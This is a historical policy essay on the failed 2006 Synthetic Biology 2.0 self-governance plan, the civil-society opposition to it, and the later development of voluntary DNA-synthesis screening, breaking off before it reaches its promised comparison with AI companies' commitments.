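# The Synthetic Biology 2.0 self-governance plan of 2006, its rejection by civil society, and what it implies for AI companies' voluntary commitments

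## What was proposed at Berkeley in 2006 and what was adopted

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms using engineering methods. In May 2006 its practitioners held their second international meeting, Synthetic Biology 2.0 (SB2.0), at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisers had planned a vote on the last day on self-governance, meaning safety and security rules that the field would apply to itself without force of law. Just before the meeting, 38 civil society organisations (campaign groups, unions, farmers' bodies and others) published an open letter asking the organisers to withdraw the plan. The conference held no formal vote. A week after it closed, a draft declaration appeared with four resolutions, most of them milder than the original proposals.

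### Synthetic biology and the trade in made-to-order DNA

Scientists had been altering genes since the 1970s, mostly by trial and error. The Harvard geneticist George Church, interviewed in *Constructive Biology* (2006), described synthetic biology as the engineers' version of that work, with interchangeable parts and specification sheets. Results presented at Berkeley included yeast that makes a precursor of an antimalarial drug and bacteria that invade tumour cells.

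Work of this kind needs DNA, and by 2006 a laboratory could buy it from a gene-synthesis company, which receives a sequence over the internet, builds the molecule chemically and ships it. The worry was that someone might order the genetic material of a pathogen. In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook had made working poliovirus from synthetic material. Virologists had known for twenty years that DNA copied from the virus could start an infection. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the new result changed the policy debate because the group needed no live virus to start from, only sequence data and oligonucleotides (short pieces of DNA) that anyone could buy.

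Some companies had begun to screen orders before filling them, checking for hazardous sequences and sometimes also checking that the customer was legitimate. After the anthrax letters of 2001, one of them, Blue Heron Biotech, agreed to test a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. A person then had to look into each match. Screening was voluntary, but in December 2004 Congress had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying 25 years to life, and manufacturers feared that they might fill an order for it without knowing.

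Sources differ on how many companies screened their orders. A survey by the journalist Peter Aldhous, published in *New Scientist* in November 2005, found that five of twelve DNA synthesis companies systematically checked their orders, and the SB2.0 declaration later used this figure. According to the Berkeley policy paper behind the planned vote, most companies screened and a few did not. The word "systematically" may account for the difference. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes practices that varied from company to company, with a few firms resisting screening entirely, so quite possibly most firms did some screening but fewer than half screened every order.

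### The white paper and the planned vote

Jay Keasling of Berkeley and Drew Endy of MIT announced the plan on OpenWetWare, a wiki that the field used, on the page *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety*. They wrote that most ideas for making the field safer would need new regulations, laws or treaties, but some would not. Day three of the conference would be a chance to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives". Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy had spent three months looking for measures that would reduce what Keasling and Endy called "already-small" risks, that a community vote could put into effect, and that had broad support among the more than two dozen synthetic biologists it interviewed.

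The result was a white paper of April 2006, *From Understanding to Action*, by Stephen Maurer, Keith Lucas and Starr Terrell. Its executive summary, reproduced on OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions*, contains six proposals. Only one included a sanction: members of the community should boycott any gene-synthesis company that had not adopted current best-practice screening by 1 January 2007. Members should also prepare better watch-lists of dangerous sequences, and better software, in time for the third meeting. A confidential hotline would give free expert advice to anyone contemplating a risky experiment, including amateurs with no university safety committee. Members would affirm an ethical duty to investigate dangerous behaviour and, if necessary, report it. A clearinghouse would collect and track safety and security problems that members noticed. The community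 would also endorse research priorities such as safer host organisms and genetic "bar codes", and press funders to pay for them.

Town hall meetings followed at Berkeley on 18 April and at MIT on 21 April, both webcast. The organisers of a European-American workshop in Virginia offered to take up the proposals on 23 April. The wiki page collected many comments from the MIT meeting and from later visitors under the heading "Items That Need Addressing Before Community-Wide Vote", and most concerned the boycott.

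Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at Northwestern University, pointed out that a buyer could assemble a gene from oligonucleotides, for which nobody had a working screening method. She wanted the resolution to include this limitation, to avoid creating a false sense of security. The same entry raises the question of what share of synthesis orders the community placed, which would affect how well a boycott could work. Natalie Kuldell wanted to know who would define best practice and who spoke for the community. Sri Kosuri noted that there was no procedure for customers whose orders failed screening, and John Cumbers asked for a way to test compliance. Willy Valdivia warned that a skilled biologist could order a sequence close to a pathogen's but missing from the database. Andrew Hessel doubted that the scheme could work at all, given the number of suppliers and synthesis machines worldwide. Endy,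 who had co-signed the announcement, called the January date arbitrary.

Maurer replied that nobody had to invent best practice, because most of the industry already had procedures. He said that a few companies gained a competitive advantage by skipping them, and that the boycott would close that loophole. Anyone who wanted more detail, he said, should find out what most companies did. This fairly answers Kuldell's first question, but it does not address Zoloth's point, since a boycott of careless gene makers leaves the oligonucleotide route open.

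The other proposals attracted much less comment. Kristala Jones Prather thought the hotline duplicated the federal Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and Endy suggested aiming it at people who worked outside institutions with such oversight. The page records no objections to the duty to report, the clearinghouse or the research priorities.

### The open letter and the meeting

The open letter came out just before the conference. ETC Group, a campaign organisation that signed it, issued a news release, *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006), dated 18 May. The copy published with the letter's full text, in Sciences Citoyennes' *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006), is dated 19 May. Both give the number of signatory organisations as 38, which matches the published list, but *Policing ourselves* (2006), a piece in *Nature*,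 gives 35. The signatories wanted binding public oversight and saw the plan as a repeat of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists set their own rules for genetic engineering.

The 38 organisations addressed the letter to the conference "concerning the 'community-wide vote'" and its resolutions for 1 January 2007. They were therefore rejecting the white paper's package and the plan to vote on it, not the four resolutions of the declaration, which did not yet exist.

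Some 300 people attended from 20 to 22 May. Two days went to research talks, and on the third the conferees discussed security and risk, public understanding, ownership and sharing, and the organisation of the community. UCSF's *Scientists Ponder Human Impacts of Synthetic Biology* reports that journalists from *Nature*, *New Scientist* and the *Guardian* attended. It quotes *Nature*'s online report of 22 May, which said the scientists hoped that by regulating themselves they could "stave off attempts to set controls or limits on the field". Self-governance was evidently still under consideration several days after the letter became public.

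Some attendees proposed that DNA synthesis firms should screen their orders and report suspicious ones to law enforcement, but the attendees as a whole "did not formally vote on" the recommendation, Epstein and colleagues write. Their review dates from twenty years after the event, but Gerald Epstein was familiar with it. With Garfinkel, Endy and others, he co-wrote *Synthetic Genomics* (2007), a study of DNA synthesis policy that was under way at the time.

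### From six proposals to four resolutions

The meeting produced the *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), posted on OpenWetWare as a revised public draft dated 29 May, with comments open until 7 June. The declaration cited the five-of-twelve survey, described DNA synthesis as a plausible way around existing safety review, and predicted that under current practice the technology was "likely to eventually facilitate the production of threats" to health and the environment. It also acknowledged that existing screening software could not recognise novel hazards and raised too many false alarms for companies with a high volume of orders.

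The remedies they offered were narrower than the white paper's.

| White paper, April 2006 | Draft declaration, 29 May 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying from companies without best-practice screening by 1 January 2007 | Support for screening by all companies; encouragement to avoid those that do not systematically check orders | Softened: no deadline, and "encourage" replaces "should stop" |
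| Better watch-lists and software, ready for the third meeting | An open working group to develop better, freely available software | Kept, but with only a progress report due by the third meeting |
| Confidential hotline | None | Dropped |
| Duty to investigate and report dangerous behaviour | None | Dropped |
| Clearinghouse for safety and security problems | None | Dropped |
| Endorsed research priorities | None, beyond the screening software | Dropped as a general programme |
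| None | Discussion among researchers of "biological security and biological justice" | New |
| None | Discussion with "all stakeholders" of governance options, "including self-governance" | New |

A footnote in the draft describes the screening resolution as "consistent with the first and second options" of the white paper. The draft does not mention the other four options. This is slightly odd, because the boycott had drawn the heaviest criticism in April and survived in recognisable form, while three proposals to which nobody had recorded an objection were dropped. In one respect the draft goes further than the white paper's summary, because it includes validation of customers as well as of orders. The wiki had marked customer validation as disputed a month earlier.

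In April, the plan was for the conference to put self-governance into effect by voting. By the end of May, the fourth resolution had made it one of several options that "all stakeholders" would help to develop and "policymakers and others" could then consider. Neither of the discussion resolutions required any specific action, and the one on discussion among researchers kept that conversation inside the science and engineering communities.

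The drafters set dates for some commitments, so one can check whether they were met. The software working group was to start by August 2006 and publish a technical progress report by the third meeting, in Zurich in June 2007. Materials from the policy study that Epstein and Endy were working on, with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, were to be public by November 2006.

There is no sign that anyone signed the declaration, whether or not anyone voted on it. The "we" of the resolutions refers to signatories, and according to a footnote, conferees would be asked to sign once the revisions were complete. MIT's archive still holds the text, under SB2.0 conferees' *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), as a public draft. John Brockman's introduction to the Church interview, published on 25 June 2006, more than two weeks after comments had closed,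 quotes the conference website as saying that the community "is developing a written statement". The field's own news archive, OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:News*, lists the public draft and then seven more years of announcements, but no final version. A signed copy could still turn up, but the declaration most likely never got past the draft, and in that case "adopted" is too strong a word for any of it.

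### Why the code was not adopted

Contemporaries disagreed about the cause. BioEdge's *Engineers of Synthetic Life Search for Guidelines*, a bioethics news item written the week after the conference, says the scientists yielded "to public pressure" and deferred the code. ETC Group gave much the same account in *The G(e)nomes of Zurich* (2007), saying the plans "were quietly dropped" after 38 organisations signed the letter. ETC Group had reason to claim credit, and BioEdge gives no evidence for its explanation beyond the order of events.

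Arnason, in *Synthetic Biology between Self-Regulation and Public Discourse* (2017), also reports opposition among the scientists. The source is again Aldhous, whose *New Scientist* article of 23 May 2006, the day after the conference closed, was headlined "Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines". The article deserves some weight because the magazine had a reporter at the meeting and Aldhous already knew the subject from the survey. It is also consistent with the wiki, where members of the field had been raising objections to the boycott weeks before the letter appeared.

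The draft shows the influence of both outside critics and insiders. Its language on inclusive governance and "biological justice" responds to the critics in nearly their own terms, and a footnote to "biological justice" cites a book edited by Brian Tokar, who is listed on the open letter as the contact for one of the signatory organisations. The missing deadline looks more like a concession to insiders, including Endy. Outside pressure is a poor explanation for the loss of the hotline and the duty to report, because the signatories thought the package was too weak and did not object to those measures themselves.

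So the letter probably helped turn a vote into a consultation, and the scientists' doubts probably did more to reduce the contents. Who decided not to hold the vote, and when, is unknown. The two pressures partly overlapped, because the signatories had supported their claim that the proposals would be ineffectual by quoting a scientific insider, the chair of the recent "Town Hall Meeting" in Boston, who did not expect them to have "a significant impact on the misuse of this technology".

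## The arguments for and against self-governance

### Acting before the law does

On OpenWetWare, Keasling and Endy argued only for taking the few steps that needed no legislation, not for replacing law with self-governance. But Keasling was wary of regulation. In a magazine interview that December, he said that anyone who wanted to regulate the industry had to accept that nobody would develop cheap antimalarial drugs or new biofuels.

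The theoretical case for self-governance came from Stephen Maurer, the lawyer who led the work on the white paper. In *Self-Governance in Science* (2017), he argues that science and trade now cross so many borders that national rules and treaties are often impractical. Buyers can enforce a private standard across borders through their choice of suppliers. If a laboratory in Boston refuses to buy from a careless supplier abroad, the supplier loses money whatever the law in its own country.

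Maurer's precedents start with the medieval University of Paris. French kings let it decide which books to suppress, and it used its buying power to put uncooperative publishers out of business. The white paper proposed something quite close to this for gene-synthesis companies. In Maurer's modern example, American fire insurers required manufacturers to have their products certified by a private body, Underwriters Laboratories, and companies without certification regularly lost market share.

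Maurer uses a 1983 model by the economist Carl Shapiro to explain why a company would keep a promise that costs it money. In the model, firms earn a premium from customers for keeping high standards. A firm that only pretends to keep them saves the cost and still collects the premium until someone catches it. Honesty is more profitable if customers would notice cheating at once, or if the premium is worth more in the long run than one round of cheating. If a firm earns an extra *p* a year and the interest rate is *r*, its reputation is worth about *p/r*, and it should comply as long as *p/r* exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. At 5 per cent, an extra $10,000 a year is worth $200,000. Maurer adds that enforcement gets easier when the enforcers expect a violation to hurt their own businesses.

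Synthetic biologists met that last condition fairly well, since an attack with mail-order DNA would have turned the public against every laboratory in the field, but they met Shapiro's conditions badly. Screening doesn't change the gene a customer receives, so customers could not tell whether a company had screened its orders, and the wiki records no answer to John Cumbers's question about how to test compliance. In Shapiro's terms, the reward was going to the careless firms, whose advantage Maurer wanted the boycott to remove. A boycott could reverse this only if its participants placed a large share of the orders, and nobody on the wiki knew what share they placed.

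Maurer describes how the Fashion Originator's Guild of America enforced a boycott during the Depression. Its members, who made 60 per cent of the quality women's wear sold in the United States, stopped supplying retailers they considered unethical. At least 12,000 retailers cooperated, more than half of them under protest. The guild ran random audits and held trials and appeals for violators, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down because antitrust law did not allow private "tribunals" of this kind. Participants in the MIT town hall had asked for compliance tests and a way to settle disputes, but adding these to the 2006 plan would have made its boycott more like the guild's and could have exposed it to a similar legal challenge. One participant, Ken Oye, wanted the organisers to study the history of secondary boycotts first. The legal risk may still have been manageable, since Maurer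 notes that the ruling left plenty of room for standard-setting and that the country had at least 25,000 private standards by the late 1980s.

Maurer also gives an example of scientists acting when the government declined to. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to withhold results on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot in Paris published anyway, Columbia University followed, and the British and German governments began secret atomic programmes. When physicists later asked the US War Department to impose censorship, it told them to do it themselves. In 1940, after the fall of France, Gregory Breit of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers to a committee that could delay sensitive ones until the end of the war. Maurer thinks this arrangement largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor.

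So a scientific community can act before the law does. But the first attempt failed because one laboratory refused to wait, and the second needed a world war and the help of editors, who were independent of the laboratories and could refuse them. The 2006 plan included no outside party with that power.

Maurer's later work with companies went better. In 2007 he helped a European trade group write a screening standard, and he recalls that firms which had bitterly opposed it changed their position once the drug company AstraZeneca began praising self-regulation. Edward You of the FBI told Scientific American, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, that this was not a problem "you can solve in a meeting in a hotel conference room". Maurer replies in the book that private regulation is always made that way. He also warned, in a press article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that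 a single company persisting with a lower standard could drag the rest down to it.

### The open letter

Few of the 38 organisations that signed the open letter specialised in biological weapons, the main danger discussed in the white paper, though the Sunshine Project did. The other signatories included Greenpeace International, Friends of the Earth International, an international union of food and farm workers, the National Farmers Union of Canada, Britain's Soil Association, and groups from Ecuador, Brazil, Peru, India and Pakistan. Some scientists were represented through the International Network of Engineers and Scientists for Global Responsibility.

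Late signatures probably explain why the count varies. ETC Group announced 35 organisations in what looks like an early copy of its news release, and *Nature* presumably took its figure from there. ETC Group's background paper for the press, *Synthetic Biology* (2006), gives 35 in the text but 39 names in the list below it. Compared with the list that Sciences Citoyennes printed under the letter, the additional name is Social Equity in Environmental Decisions, a British group. It is unclear whether the group signed late or dropped out.

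The signatories objected that the vote would go ahead "without consulting or involving broader social groups". The objection was accurate, because the organisers had consulted mostly people within the field. The Berkeley team interviewed synthetic biologists, the town halls took place at the field's two main centres, and the wiki was open for editing to "all members of the Synthetic Biology community". Campaigners later complained that the organisers had turned them away for lack of space when they tried to register for the conference. Endy thought the field was one of the most open and self-critical ever. In a reply published by Salon (2007), ETC Group granted that Endy had always answered its questions thoughtfully, but the group still disagreed because it wanted a part in the decision as well as answers.

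The second objection was to the scientists' financial interests. ETC Group wrote that most of the field's scientific leaders had founded their own start-ups, and that people who stood to profit from synthetic biology should not govern it. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said that scientists creating new life forms could not "act as judge and jury". Keasling had indeed founded Amyris Biotechnologies to sell the products of engineered microbes. He, Endy and Church were also among the founders of Codon Devices, which built DNA to order, so the boycott would have applied to a company that two of the conference's organisers had helped to start.

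The founders' conflict of interest gives more reason to expect rules that suit their companies than rules that are lax. A company that already screens carefully gains from a boycott of those that do not, and Brian Baynes, named with Church on a Codon patent application, used the wiki to ask for a broader definition of best practice that included checks on customers. Maurer answers the charge of insincerity by citing an earlier project with geneticists, where he found that most of the scientists wanted self-governance to work. If it was a fraud on the public, he writes, "these scientists were also victims". But Mayer had called the scientists "well-meaning but self-interested". She had not accused anyone of fraud, and the scientists could have a conflict of interest even if they meant well.

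The signatories said the proposals dealt with terrorists and other "evildoers" but ignored the harm that careful scientists might do by accident, as well as ownership, livelihoods and ecology. ETC Group overstated the neglect of accidents when it wrote that the code addressed "only biosecurity risks", since its own summary of the proposals included a hotline for biosafety questions and support for "inherently safe organisms". ETC Group also gave no source for its claim that the products of synthetic biology could be ten times as potent and invasive as those of ordinary biotechnology. Some people in the field shared the worry about accidents. Reshma Shetty suggested on the wiki that members should publish the sequence and documentation of any synthetic organism after an uncontrolled release.

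The second half was correct, as the conference's showpiece illustrates. Drug companies extracted the antimalarial artemisinin from sweet wormwood, which around a thousand smallholders grew in East Africa. Yeast that made the drug's precursor might save a great many lives and also ruin those farmers' market. A code on screening and hotlines does not address that harm. The signatories wanted governments and farmers involved because, as a synthetic biologist could fairly point out, a scientific meeting has no business settling farm policy.

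They also predicted that voluntary measures would be ineffectual and would still keep legislation away. ETC Group argued that a public image of responsibility can delay regulation whatever the rules achieve, so legislators might hold off even though ineffective rules should not satisfy them. The letter offered little evidence of ineffectiveness beyond the remark by Endy, who chaired the Boston town hall. The remark is damaging because Endy had co-signed the plan, though he was judging these particular proposals and not self-governance in general.

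Instead of the vote, the signatories asked for "strong mandatory measures" based on the precautionary principle, under which the promoters of a technology must show that it is safe before they use it. They wanted public debate at local, national and global levels, with social movements and marginalised peoples helping to design it. The letter named no agency or bill. Its weakest point was that the signatories wanted the organisers to withdraw the only concrete security measures proposed, but offered no interim plan for DNA orders while legislatures deliberated.

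Later demands were more specific. Within a year ETC Group was asking governments to prohibit the environmental release of synthetic organisms until there had been a wide debate and strong rules were in force. In October 2011 it joined five other groups in taking the matter to a treaty body, through the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology's *A Submission to the Convention on Biological Diversity's Subsidiary Body*. The fullest statement is *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology* (2012), by Friends of the Earth U.S., International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group, which was endorsed by a coalition that included labour, religious and indigenous organisations. It calls for precaution, mandatory regulation written specifically for synthetic biology, and a moratorium on release and commercial use until such rules exist.

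### Doubts inside the field

The scientists who commented on the plan worried more about how it would work than about its limits. Natalie Kuldell asked who spoke for the community. This was a real difficulty, because the white paper's summary placed obligations on "members" without defining them, and nobody had to join anything to practise synthetic biology. Church and Shetty asked how the field would draw up its watch-lists, and Endy asked what they would be used to watch for. Maurer replied that the watch-lists were where members could show leadership by going beyond existing practice, which left members to invent the procedure. The individual attributions need some caution, since the person who summarised the town hall comments apologised in advance, on OpenWetWare's *Talk:Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Community Self-Governance Options* (2006), for any errors.

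Maurer explains the missing vote differently from both ETC Group and *New Scientist*. He remembers "a single dissenter staring down almost two hundred colleagues", but does not name the dissenter. He had seen the same thing among the geneticists. Three members out of eighty-odd announced that a long-planned vote would be "unethical" and would "split the community", and three hours later the majority left without having called for a show of hands.

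Maurer helped to organise the effort, so his recollection is good evidence that an objection from inside the field stopped the vote. His account of one person blocking a willing majority is less convincing. About a dozen named people had attached questions or conditions to the proposals in April, and one objector can hardly stop two hundred colleagues who are determined to vote. His account also somewhat weakens his own case for self-governance, whose main attraction was speed, because a community that one member can halt is not obviously faster than a legislature. By 2011, Maurer was calling the field's security agenda "stalled" in *End of the Beginning or Beginning of the End?*.

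The most searching criticism came six months after the conference, in *Power and responsibility* (2006) by Roger Brent, who directed the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley. Brent wrote that the field's actual projects, such as microbes that make plastic or artemisinin, posed zero risk, and he called synthetic biologists "extremely proactive" about the dangers of DNA synthesis. But he objected that they had marked off a small part of genetic engineering, promised to behave well within it, and reserved the right to move the boundary whenever they liked. He compared the boundary to an eruv, the cord around an Orthodox Jewish neighbourhood within which the faithful may do certain things on the Sabbath.

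Most of the world's genetic engineering took place outside synthetic biology, among people who were largely unaware of the field's work. They used older techniques, which carried dangers that the field's promises did not cover. Brent guessed that the number of people with the relevant skills had been growing by about 10 per cent a year for decades, with or without synthetic biology. If that is right, perfect compliance with the white paper would have lowered the total danger only slightly. Outsiders also took "synthetic biology" to mean genetic engineering in general, so they were likely to think a promise about one part of it covered all of it.

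Maurer could answer that a small reduction in risk is still worth having when it takes little effort. Brent's essay does not deny this, but he wanted the field to put its effort elsewhere. He argued for faster detection of unexpected pathogens, and for "social controls" that might include criminal penalties or licensing, which synthetic biologists would help to explain and shape. He also wanted synthetic biologists to admit what they did not know. The white paper's hotline was for people planning "experiments of concern", a term with a precise meaning in an earlier report on biological research and security. Brent had read interviews from that summer about such experiments, and had the impression that in some of them neither the students asking the questions nor the synthetic biologists answering knew the term had a precise meaning.

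Brent's argument is also a problem for the signatories. The Principles demand regulation specific to synthetic biology, which would need a legal definition of the field, and anyone working just outside that definition would escape the regulation.

### Asilomar in 1975 and 2025

The signatories based much of their case on history. In February 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on terms for resuming experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), some of which they had suspended the year before. Enthusiasts for SB2.0 liked to compare it to Asilomar, and David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, gave the keynote at Berkeley. The signatories wrote that Asilomar "had the result of preempting public debate and preventing government action". A few lines later they claimed only that it had delayed appropriate regulation.

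The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 did not prevent government regulation or silence the public. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that built on Asilomar's recommendations and bound the researchers it funded. Maurer describes the scientists at Asilomar as having asked the federal government to regulate them. They were admired for this, but he writes that if truckers had asked for similar rules, journalists would have accused them of trying to "capture" their regulators. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory, and then had a panel of ordinary residents review the research.

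The weaker claim is harder to dismiss. The guidelines were a condition of federal funding, so they did not bind companies that took none. Scientists lobbied against several bills that Congress considered in 1977, and none passed. Asilomar may have helped defeat them by making the matter look settled, but fears about the research were also fading, and nobody can say whether a law would have passed without the meeting. The signatories were right that the organisers had kept social and ethical questions off the agenda.

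Asilomar therefore led to government rules and may have spared the field a statute. This makes it a poor precedent for the Berkeley plan, because the biologists of 1975 gave their recommendations to a federal agency that could withhold grants, whereas the white paper's proposals relied on customers and conscience, and its only request to funding agencies was for research money. The signatories missed this difference.

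In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary summit, the Spirit of Asilomar, which 49 civil society organisations rejected as a closed-door event. The 2006 signatories had made the same complaint about the Berkeley meeting. In response, the draft declaration promised discussion with "all stakeholders", but a year later ETC Group (2007) reported that no such dialogue had taken place.

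## What became of the promise to screen DNA orders

### The declaration's deadlines

The declaration's drafters had promised materials from the Sloan-funded policy study by November 2006. The study's final report, *Synthetic Genomics*, came out in October 2007, though some of the materials may have been available earlier. It set out options, such as requiring companies to screen orders with approved software and having officials at a customer's institution confirm that the customer was legitimate, but recommended none of them. Epstein and colleagues write that these ideas, especially mandatory screening, have since won wide support from industry and others but had still not taken effect as of June 2026.

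It is unclear what happened to the working group on screening software, which was to start by August 2006 and report by June 2007. Epstein and colleagues trace the development of screening tools in some detail and never mention the group, which suggests that it achieved little, though it may have met. Others eventually produced the free software. In 2019 the MIT Media Lab launched SecureDNA, which compares orders with a database of hazardous sequences while both are encrypted. This keeps customers' designs secret and prevents anyone from reading the database as a list of dangerous DNA. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation launched in 2024, offers an open-source screening tool.

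### The Guardian's order

In June 2006 the *Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail order, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs long, while the whole genome has about 185,000. The journalist had taken scientific advice on making it as harmless as possible, and had corresponded with Drew Endy about the design in May, the month of the Berkeley meeting.

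Some biosecurity specialists have since pointed out that buying short pieces is only the first step of a complicated process. The order also exposed a gap in the screening resolution. Companies reportedly did not screen oligonucleotides at the time, because short sequences set off too many false alarms. Laurie Zoloth had asked in April for the resolution to state this limitation, two months before the *Guardian* demonstrated the problem.

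That summer seven companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis to align their security practices. They included Blue Heron and Codon Devices, the firm that Keasling, Endy and Church had helped found. They wanted to prevent misuse, but also to lobby for regulation they considered sensible and to avoid more laws like the smallpox statute of 2004. By October 2007 they and the FBI had set up a channel for reporting suspicious orders, much as some attendees at Berkeley had proposed. But the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

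In *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012), Kenneth Oye, the MIT political scientist who had wanted the organisers to study the history of boycotts, gives the *Guardian* most of the credit for the industry's response. He recounts that the journalists also tried to get smallpox parts from Randy Rettberg, president of the student competition iGEM. Rettberg was suspicious but did not then know enough about law enforcement to call the FBI. Oye argues that if Rettberg had called, the story would have lost its impact and the companies would probably not have acted.

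This is a little too strong, because Blue Heron had been screening since soon after the anthrax letters and, according to Issues in Science and Technology, many other suppliers had started by the middle of the decade. Still, a newspaper headline calling for urgent regulation is a more plausible reason for seven competitors to cooperate than an unsigned draft on a wiki.

### Two industry codes

In April 2007 five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), the European trade group that Maurer helped. Its members agreed that they should not compete on security. They drafted a code of conduct openly and let any firm take part. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would examine the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling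 the order.

Having experts review orders cost money, and the price of DNA was falling. In mid-2009 the two largest gene makers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed checking orders automatically against a regularly updated list of hazardous sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper than the IASB's method but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Maurer had warned that a single company with a lower standard could drag the others down, and now the two largest were proposing one. They withdrew the proposal by September, after critics objected that it was weaker than what many firms were already doing.

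This episode is the best evidence in this history for voluntary rules. The two companies had a commercial reason to lower the standard and no law to stop them, but they backed down. Customers probably helped, if Maurer is right that AstraZeneca's praise for self-regulation changed the minds of firms that had opposed the code.

The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Companies that adopted it could display a seal of approval, which the association planned to back with annual certification. It was also considering sending fake orders to check that members screened them, which would have been one answer to John Cumbers, who had asked in 2006 how to test compliance. All five members signed, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed. Blue Heron and GeneArt refused, because the code left technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

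Two weeks later Blue Heron, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced a rival body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol. These five firms held more than 80 per cent of the world market for synthetic genes. Their rules were almost the same as the IASB's, including the use of a human expert. But the firms had written them in secret, and only members would have a say in changing them.

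The open letter's signatories accused the Berkeley organisers of making rules among interested parties. That accusation fits the IGSC far better, since the organisers at least webcast their town halls and published the comments. The IGSC's protocol has also lasted much longer than anything written at Berkeley, and it reached its third version in September 2024.

### Why companies complied

In 2012 Oye judged that critics who expected voluntary screening to fail were wrong, "at least at present". Firms in the IASB and the IGSC appeared to be following the US government's 2010 screening guidance. He relied largely on what senior managers told him and on a meeting of officials and companies in Heidelberg that March, so his evidence is better on motives than on how well the screening worked.

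The managers said that screening cost them little. Companies rejected almost all orders from Iran and Pakistan, and some from customers elsewhere who lacked a research record or a recognised institution, but they lost few sales. When customers complained about delays, the companies could blame the government by describing its voluntary guidance as a requirement. The managers also feared being sued if they ignored the guidance and their DNA harmed someone. One did not want to argue, as gun makers do, that the user was to blame. They also expected that a company caught ignoring the guidance would attract bad publicity and stricter regulation, especially in the European Union.

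Of the reasons Oye gives for companies' compliance, only the low cost did not involve government. Companies used official guidance to placate customers, expected courts to judge them against it, and complied partly to avoid stricter rules. Oye's account therefore supports a narrower form of self-governance than the white paper's, which would have relied on customers for enforcement. The companies followed voluntary rules while a government was telling them what it expected and might have imposed stricter ones.

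Oye doubted that the arrangement would last. Screening relied on lists of known pathogens, so it could miss dangerous DNA that came from unlisted organisms or was designed from scratch. Intermediaries were starting to buy DNA on behalf of others, which made it harder to know the real user. Countries and amateurs whom the companies refused to serve had a reason to acquire their own synthesis machines, and some drug companies already preferred to make DNA in-house. Customers would also notice screening delays more as synthesis got faster.

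When the US government asked for comments on its guidance in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligonucleotides, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert labor did not. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that companies that skip screening can therefore offer lower prices and faster delivery, and that they attract customers whose orders would have drawn scrutiny elsewhere.

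### How many companies screen

In 2015 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that US companies were widely complying with the voluntary guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The IGSC's members now include BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, although China has no national screening policy.

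The worldwide figure looks much worse. Zakaria and colleagues cite a map compiled by IBBIS on which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10 per cent, have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Comparing this figure with the five of twelve in the 2005 survey doesn't show that screening has declined, because the survey covered a few companies and the map covers hundreds, many in countries where nobody has asked for screening. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

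Both accounts can be accurate, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA. Screening by those companies would cover most sales, but someone with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a strategy from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. The 2006 declaration had supported screening by all companies.

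In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported a test of whether screening works. They had placed disguised orders related to a regulated virus with 38 companies, and 36 had been willing to fill them. Twelve of the 13 IGSC members in the test failed it, so members did about as badly as non-members. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both sequences and customers correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Even on the IGSC's account, the test suggests that a connection with a respected institution makes companies much more willing to fill an order.

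In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The team also helped write a software patch, and in a second test the patched tools missed only 3 per cent of the malicious orders. Companies have kept improving their screening without being legally required to, but the improvements reach only the firms that take part.

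### Did voluntary screening delay the law?

In December 2006, within seven months of the Berkeley meeting, a US federal advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended common screening standards and a requirement that suppliers screen their orders. It also wanted federal funding to depend on buying from suppliers that complied.

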